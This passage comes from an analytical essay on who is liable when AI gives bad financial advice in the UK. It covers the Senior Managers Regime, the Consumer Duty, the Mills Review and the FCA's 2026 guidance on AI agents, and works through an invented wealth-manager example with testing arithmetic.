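The client can make that calculation by showing what a competent adviser would have recommended, without having to explain the model. A claim about a fault inside a trading model is harder because it requires working out what the model would have done without the fault. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) discusses a suggestion that a court might approach causation differently if the firm can't replay the decision from saved records. It also argues that when several parties' negligence combines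 to cause a loss, a claimant may succeed against one that materially contributed to it. That could help a client if a supplier's faulty data and an adviser's failure to check it both contributed to the loss.

A platform that only carries out orders usually has no duty to judge whether they are wise. A client who sues has to identify a specific failure, such as an order the platform changed or a promised limit that didn't work. The contract matters most, and it can bind the platform too. Quoine's terms said it took no responsibility for users' losses, but it still lost the case because it had broken its own promise that trades were final. UK consumers can also challenge unfair terms.

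**The developer** of a model is the hardest to sue. A client whose adviser uses the model normally has no contract with the developer, and English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant took responsibility for the advice. A developer could say, as Mattes did about K1, that it supplied signals and someone else decided how to trade on them. A saver who uses a chatbot directly does have a contract with its provider, but the provider may state in its terms that the chatbot's answers aren't financial advice. The saver's case would be stronger if the provider had advertised the chatbot as a financial adviser.

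## The UK rules that hold named managers responsible for AI

UK regulators can penalise individual managers as well as firms for bad AI advice, even when a client can't win in court. They do so under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other FCA-authorised firms since 2019. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when senior bankers had often escaped blame by saying they didn't know what their staff were doing, a defence that managers could now try with AI models.

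### What the regulator has to prove

Each senior manager answers to the regulator for a defined part of the firm, set out in a Statement of Responsibilities. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can act against a manager who doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in that area, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A code of conduct also requires managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively. The burden of proof is on the regulator. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that idea in 2016.

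In an invented example, a wealth management firm buys its advice model from a supplier, which updates the model every week. Human advisers pass the recommendations on to clients. After one update, the model misreads when clients will need their money and starts recommending mostly shares to people who plan to spend their savings within two years.

| The regulator must show that | Evidence against the head of advice | Possible reply |
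|---|---|---|
| The firm broke a rule | Clients received unsuitable advice | The advice was reasonable and the market fell |
| The breach was in the manager's area | The Statement of Responsibilities covers investment advice | The fault was in the technology, which a colleague runs |
| The manager didn't take reasonable steps | Nobody at the firm tested the updates | The supplier said it had tested them |

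The chief operations officer normally answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls, so either might also be held responsible. There is no senior manager role specifically for AI, and both regulators told MPs they didn't need one. Addleshaw Goddard thinks managers who use AI in their own areas are unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in technology or risk. That seems right for the head of advice, whose main job is to make sure advice suits clients. A dedicated head of AI would be easier to hold responsible, but other managers might then stop asking about the models their own staff use.

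The hardest question is what counts as "reasonable steps". According to the blog Burning Cost (2026), Sheldon Mills asked in a speech what the phrase means when a firm's pricing model has parts the firm didn't build and updates on a schedule the firm didn't approve. He didn't answer, but some arithmetic helps answer that question for the advice model.

Say the firm makes 400 recommendations a week, and the update raises the share of unsuitable ones from 2% to 6%, so 16 more clients are badly advised every week. The compliance team checks a random 25 recommendations a week. Before the update, it would find at least one unsuitable recommendation in about 40% of weeks, so a single one wouldn't cause alarm. After the update, it would still find none in about 21% of weeks. Over four weeks, the team could expect to find six unsuitable recommendations instead of the usual two. That is a fairly clear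 sign of a problem, but by then 64 more clients would have received bad advice.

The firm could instead test each update on 500 saved client cases before using it on real clients. Experienced advisers would already have agreed which recommendations suit each case. The number of failures would rise from about 10 to about 30, far more than chance would explain. The test works only if the saved cases include enough people who will need their money soon, and if the contract lets the firm hold back an update.

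A head of advice who watched the supplier's demonstration and never asked about updates would struggle to show that they had acted reasonably. One who had set up the test but missed an error affecting a type of client nobody had thought to include would have a much better defence. That defence would weaken once there was a warning. If advisers started overriding twice as many recommendations as before and the manager waited for next month's committee meeting to act, the regulator could base its case on the delay.

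### What the Consumer Duty adds for clients

The Consumer Duty has been in force since July 2023. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers through suitable products, fair value, effective communication and appropriate support, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm, monitor how customers fare and put problems right.

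So the wealth manager can't just wait for complaints. If it finds the fault after 13 weeks, about 208 more clients than usual will have had unsuitable advice, and few will have noticed if share prices have risen. The firm should trace them, tell them and correct their portfolios. The firm would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because if a supplier changes an advice model every week, some change can be expected to make the advice worse eventually.

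Clients can't sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, though they can sue over the older rule that advice must be suitable. They can also complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and can order the firm to pay. For a modest loss, complaining to the Ombudsman is usually easier than going to court.

The duty becomes harder to apply as AI makes more of the decisions. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) explain in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the Mills Review warned that a customer's one-off consent may not be enough when an agent makes many small decisions over time. They suggest that firms consider seeking ongoing consent. Someone who signed up to the weekly-updated service in January would have received advice from about 50 versions of the model by December. But if the firm asked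 for consent to every version, most clients would soon agree without reading. It would be better to ask again only when a change affects what the model may do with their money.

Customers may also not know who to complain to when a firm, a model's developer and a platform are all involved. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents to the review's survey were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something goes wrong with AI in financial services.

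### What MPs asked for and what the Mills Review found

On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA weren't doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It wanted them to run AI-specific stress tests. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, who is accountable when AI causes harm, and how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems they use.

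Addleshaw Goddard reports that the committee heard of senior managers who struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools. The committee also seems to have heard that unclear rules and fear of personal liability were discouraging some firms from using AI. If so, clients may be losing out because some firms use models their managers don't understand and others avoid models that would help.

The Mills Review followed on 6 July. It drew on the consumer survey and 140 written submissions, and no respondent wanted to change how the regime assigns responsibility. The review concluded that the regime works well while people make decisions with AI's help, but is likely to come under strain once people mainly approve what AI has prepared or watch it act.

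According to Kirk and colleagues, the review gives two reasons for this: people may be unable to see why a model made a decision, and the model's behaviour may drift over time. Both could make it harder to identify which manager was responsible in practice, and harder for that manager to prove "meaningful human control". The review still holds managers accountable when parts of a model's behaviour are "outside their direct control", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

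The evidence for this strain is mostly informed opinion, because the review is about what might happen by 2030 and includes no tests of today's systems. It also covers only consumer services, so its conclusions may not apply to trading desks.

The review recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies to more autonomous systems, but it didn't propose new senior manager roles. It suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps, along with better tools for testing AI before and after launch. Firms would monitor models continuously instead of checking them only at launch, and keep records that let them reconstruct a decision.

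Freshfields reports that the review also recommends basing the amount of human control on how risky an action is and whether the firm can reverse it. At the wealth manager, a person might have to approve moving a client's retirement savings into shares a year before the client stops work, since a loss could be permanent. A small adjustment to a 30-year-old's pension could go through automatically.

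The review also suggested that the FCA develop AI tools for its own supervisory work, provided that people still make or approve the key decisions.

### What the FCA published in October and November

On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from its supervision, contact with firms and AI testing programmes (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). The guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep working through disruption. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

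O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the guidance warns of "overreliance" on AI providers. Here the word means that a firm relies too much on a supplier, whereas the experiments on wrong AI answers tested how much people rely on a system's output. The wealth manager has both problems, because it trusts the supplier to test the updates and its advisers trust the recommendations. A second supplier would reduce the first problem but would not stop advisers from approving whatever appears on the screen. The firm could measure how often they do that by planting errors in the recommendations and counting how many the advisers catch.

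The FCA set out its approach to AI agents on 24 November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, gives the main points. The firm and its senior managers are responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it. They should be able to show that they understand:

- how much autonomy the system has
- what risks it creates
- which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

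The supplier's assurances don't transfer responsibility from the head of advice to the supplier. A monthly report on the model wouldn't count as a real-time control, but a test that stops a bad update before launch might, if it's combined with a way to switch the model off. The manager still has to decide how many errors to tolerate and how quickly to act.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Robinhood's terms mostly leave these questions to the customer. If a UK broker couldn't tell who would pay for an agent's mistake, it would probably make a person confirm each step, as the Mills Review expected.

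According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA describes two ways to delegate to an AI agent in separate advice to consumers: approving each transaction, or setting limits within which the agent can act. The FCA also tells them to find out what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong.

Technology companies may also come under FCA rules. The regulator says a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider if its agent gives financial advice or arranges products. A company whose app only explains funds might not need authorisation, but it might if it later lets the app choose and buy them. If the company needed authorisation, its own managers would become accountable too.

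### Whether managers know what is enough

Some lawyers think the 2026 publications haven't answered the Treasury Committee's question. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, says the October examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The Mills Review had also left open what "reasonable steps" means, and lawyers at CMS didn't expect the government's planned reforms of the regime to settle it (Mills). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn the FCA could take enforcement action over failings it has found at more than 200 firms.

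Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the difficulty with an invented case that predates the new guidance. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, knowing that it might behave unexpectedly in some cases. Decisions then take two days instead of a month. The outcome is the same as before for 95% of customers, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. The law firm believes there are strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but it considers the point arguable.

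The manager's culpability probably depends more on what happened after the approval than on the approval itself. With 10,000 customers, 5% is 500 people. A manager who stopped the tool after the first ten cases would probably be much less culpable than one who let it reach all 500. The warning before launch shows that the manager made an informed choice, but it also makes the harm foreseeable, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm.

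The FCA relies on broad principles, an approach that its chair, Ashley Alder, said in July had been "critical" to keeping pace with a rapidly changing environment (FCA). BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) reports that the regulator had already told the Treasury Committee it would stay neutral about technology and rely on existing rules. Detailed rules can go out of date. If the FCA had required a person to read every AI recommendation, firms would now struggle to apply that rule to agents that act hundreds of times a day.

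But guidance can specify what evidence a firm needs without naming a technology. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading date from 2017 and don't mention AI, yet regulators still apply their testing requirements to neural networks. The FCA could similarly say that a firm should test a supplier's update before using it on clients, or measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Such guidance would still apply to the next generation of models, and the head of advice would learn more from it than from the phrase "reasonable steps".

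A numerical standard has its own danger, because firms may do only the minimum. If the FCA asked for 500 test cases, some firms would choose 500 easy ones. The FCA could avoid this by publishing worked examples of sufficient and insufficient testing and letting each firm set its own numbers.

### Better oversight or more paperwork

The regime's enforcement record offers little evidence on whether personal liability improves oversight. Regulators have published few penalties against senior managers for poor supervision, and none of the well-known ones involved AI. In 2024, regulators fined Citigroup itself over the mistaken $444 billion order.

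In the most relevant case, TSB moved its customers in 2018 to a new IT platform run by an outside supplier, another company in the same group, and many lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

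A manager who accepts a supplier's word that an update to the advice model is safe, without evidence, takes much the same risk as Abarca did. His fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's, but a personal fine also damages a career. One case doesn't show how other managers reacted. Some may have tested their suppliers more thoroughly, while others may only have asked for longer letters of assurance.

Citigroup's experience suggests personal liability isn't enough by itself. The regime had applied to the bank for six years when the accident happened, and its London desk still had no hard block on the total value of a basket. But any accidents the regime has prevented elsewhere wouldn't appear in the enforcement record.

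There is better evidence that the regime creates paperwork. *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), a government consultation, reports that when the government asked for views, respondents saw the value of holding senior managers directly accountable but complained of unnecessary administrative costs. The same document says the government now aims to halve the burden while keeping individual accountability robust. Many of the respondents were firms that would save money from the change, so their complaints don't show that the paperwork is useless.

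The planned cuts mostly concern appointments and lower-level staff. A bill would let firms notify the regulator of some senior appointments instead of getting approval first, but those managers would still fall under the full regime, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The head of advice would therefore need the same evidence of reasonable steps as before.

Fear of liability could make oversight of AI worse. A worried manager might require an adviser to sign off all 400 recommendations each week, because each signature records human involvement. At three minutes each, that would take 20 hours, and the experiments on wrong AI answers suggest that many errors would still get through. Testing each update on saved cases might protect clients better, but the results would be a more awkward record for the manager because they would show how often the model fails.

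Regulators can influence that choice through the evidence they accept. If the FCA treats a signature as proof of oversight, managers will collect signatures, but if it asks for figures, they will have a reason to find out how many planted errors the advisers caught and how long the firm took to withdraw the faulty update.
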